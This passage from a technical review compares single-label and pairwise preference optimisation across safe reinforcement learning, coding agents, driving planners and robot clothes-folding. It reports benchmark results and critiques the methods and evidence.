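PreSa's generalization bound covers new segments from the drivers who produced the log, not the states that the trained policy reaches. Even for those segments it guarantees little, because an average probability of 0.95 is compatible with one segment in ten having a probability of only 0.5. Gong and colleagues also give no value for the term that depends on the flexibility of the policy network. This term may be large, because the network has more than 65,000 weights between its two hidden layers and learns from 20,000 labels.

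The bound can't distinguish a safe policy from a dangerous one if they differ only in situations missing from the log. Suppose two policies give the same probabilities to every recorded action, but when the car drifts onto an unfamiliar verge, one brakes and the other accelerates. They classify the segments equally well and have the same guarantee, even though only the one that brakes is safe to deploy. PreSa's policies exceeded the budget almost fourfold on AntCircle and almost sixfold on HopperVelocity. Either they failed the condition on the training data, or they met it and were still unsafe.

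### Coding agents

A coding agent reads a bug report, searches the code, edits files and runs commands, often over dozens of steps. In *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained such agents on whole trajectories. A trajectory is desirable if the final code passes a set of tests and undesirable if it fails. Their method, EntroPO, has a KTO-style version that uses single trajectories and a DPO-style version that uses pairs of trajectories from the same problem.

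Both versions add a reward for variety, because the agent later attempts each problem several times and repeating one solution doesn't help. If the reference policy is ten times as likely to produce one correct solution as another, the target ratio in ordinary KL-penalised training is also ten to one. EntroPO's main setting lowers it to about eight to one.

The agents first learned to use their tools by copying a stronger model. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. In the last two columns, the agent made 16 attempts and a selection procedure chose one to submit.

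| Model | Copying only | KTO-style | DPO-style | KTO-style, 16 attempts | DPO-style, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.4 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 11.5 | 11.1 |
| Gemma-3-27b | 7.0 | 10.1 | 10.5 | 17.6 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 43.8 | 51.6 | 49.8 | 59.4 | 57.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 51.5 | 53.5 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 57.5 |

Across this benchmark and a second one with 300 issues, the KTO-style version did better in 12 of 16 comparisons, the pairwise version did better in three, and they tied in one. Most differences were smaller than one percentage point and within the variation between runs. The clearest gap was for Qwen3-Coder-30B, where training on single labels did better by 1.8 points. Pairwise training did better for Gemma-3-27b on Verified, but only by 0.4 and 0.1 points.

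It is somewhat surprising that single labels did this well, because comparing two attempts at the same problem cancels out its difficulty, while the KTO-style version uses one offset averaged over all problems. An agent that fails a very hard problem after sensible work gets the same label as one that fails an easy problem through carelessness. But single labels also work for problems where every attempt failed, which can't supply a pair with a winner. They also need less memory, since training handles one long trajectory at a time instead of two.

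### Driving

*Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies KTO to a planner called EMPlan. The planner takes camera images as input, scores 256 candidate paths for the next four seconds and picks the best. It first learns from human drivers and from a simulator's ratings for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort, and KTO then fine-tunes the scores.

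For this second stage, Chen and colleagues keep the quarter of the candidates closest to the human driver's path. They combine the ratings into one reward by adding their logarithms, so good progress can't make up for leaving the road. They label paths with a reward above −0.6 desirable and those below −1.0 undesirable. This resembles TraC's division of the safe drives, but TraC drops the middle group, while EMPlan uses that group's average score as the offset.

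The average score over all candidates could be a poor offset, because many candidates are unusable. Suppose one good path scores 0.5, one middling path scores 0 and eight unusable paths score −5. The average is −3.95, so the good path lies 4.45 above it and has an influence of only 0.01. With the middling path's score as the offset, the good path's influence is 0.24.

On NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded traffic scenes, fine-tuning raised the planner's overall score from 88.3 to 89.6 out of 100. It is unclear how much KTO contributed to this gain, because the second stage also trained the planner directly on the combined reward, and Chen and colleagues never tested that part without KTO. They argue that strict pairs waste data but don't compare their planner with a pairwise version. The other vehicles in NAVSIM don't react to the planner's choices, which matters most for manoeuvres such as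 merging.

### Robot manipulation

For a robot that folds laundry, the undesirable behaviour may be a good fold that the owner doesn't like. In *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026) adapted trained robots to different ways of folding trousers, sleeves and T-shirts. For each preferred style, they used 60 demonstrations of that style and 60 of an unwanted one. Forty of the preferred demonstrations were collected first. In the other 20, a person took over from the partly trained robot during folding, which supplied corrections in states the robot had reached.

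The robot uses a *diffusion policy*, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a sequence of movements remains. The exact probability of a movement is hard to compute, so the score compares how well the policy and the reference predict the noise $\varepsilon$ that training has added to a recorded movement:

$$z = \beta\,\big(\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}\|^2 - \|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta\|^2\big)$$

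This has the same form as TraC's comparison of squared errors. Moletta and colleagues print the KTO version with the sign reversed, which would reward larger errors on the preferred demonstrations, so anyone reproducing the method should check the sign.

Their own method, RKO, uses single labels but gives more weight to demonstrations that look like ones from the other group. A preferred demonstration gets up to twice its basic weight if its camera images closely match those of an unwanted one. Training therefore concentrates on situations where the two folding styles start from nearly the same position and differ in the movement. This provides some of the benefit of comparing drives with similar starts, without anyone having to build pairs.

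They tested RKO on real robots against KTO, DPO, a pairwise method with similar weighting, and ordinary training on the preferred demonstrations alone. They report that the methods using preferences, RKO in particular, performed better than ordinary training and needed fewer preferred demonstrations. Those methods also used 60 examples of what to avoid, so part of the gain may come from the extra data.
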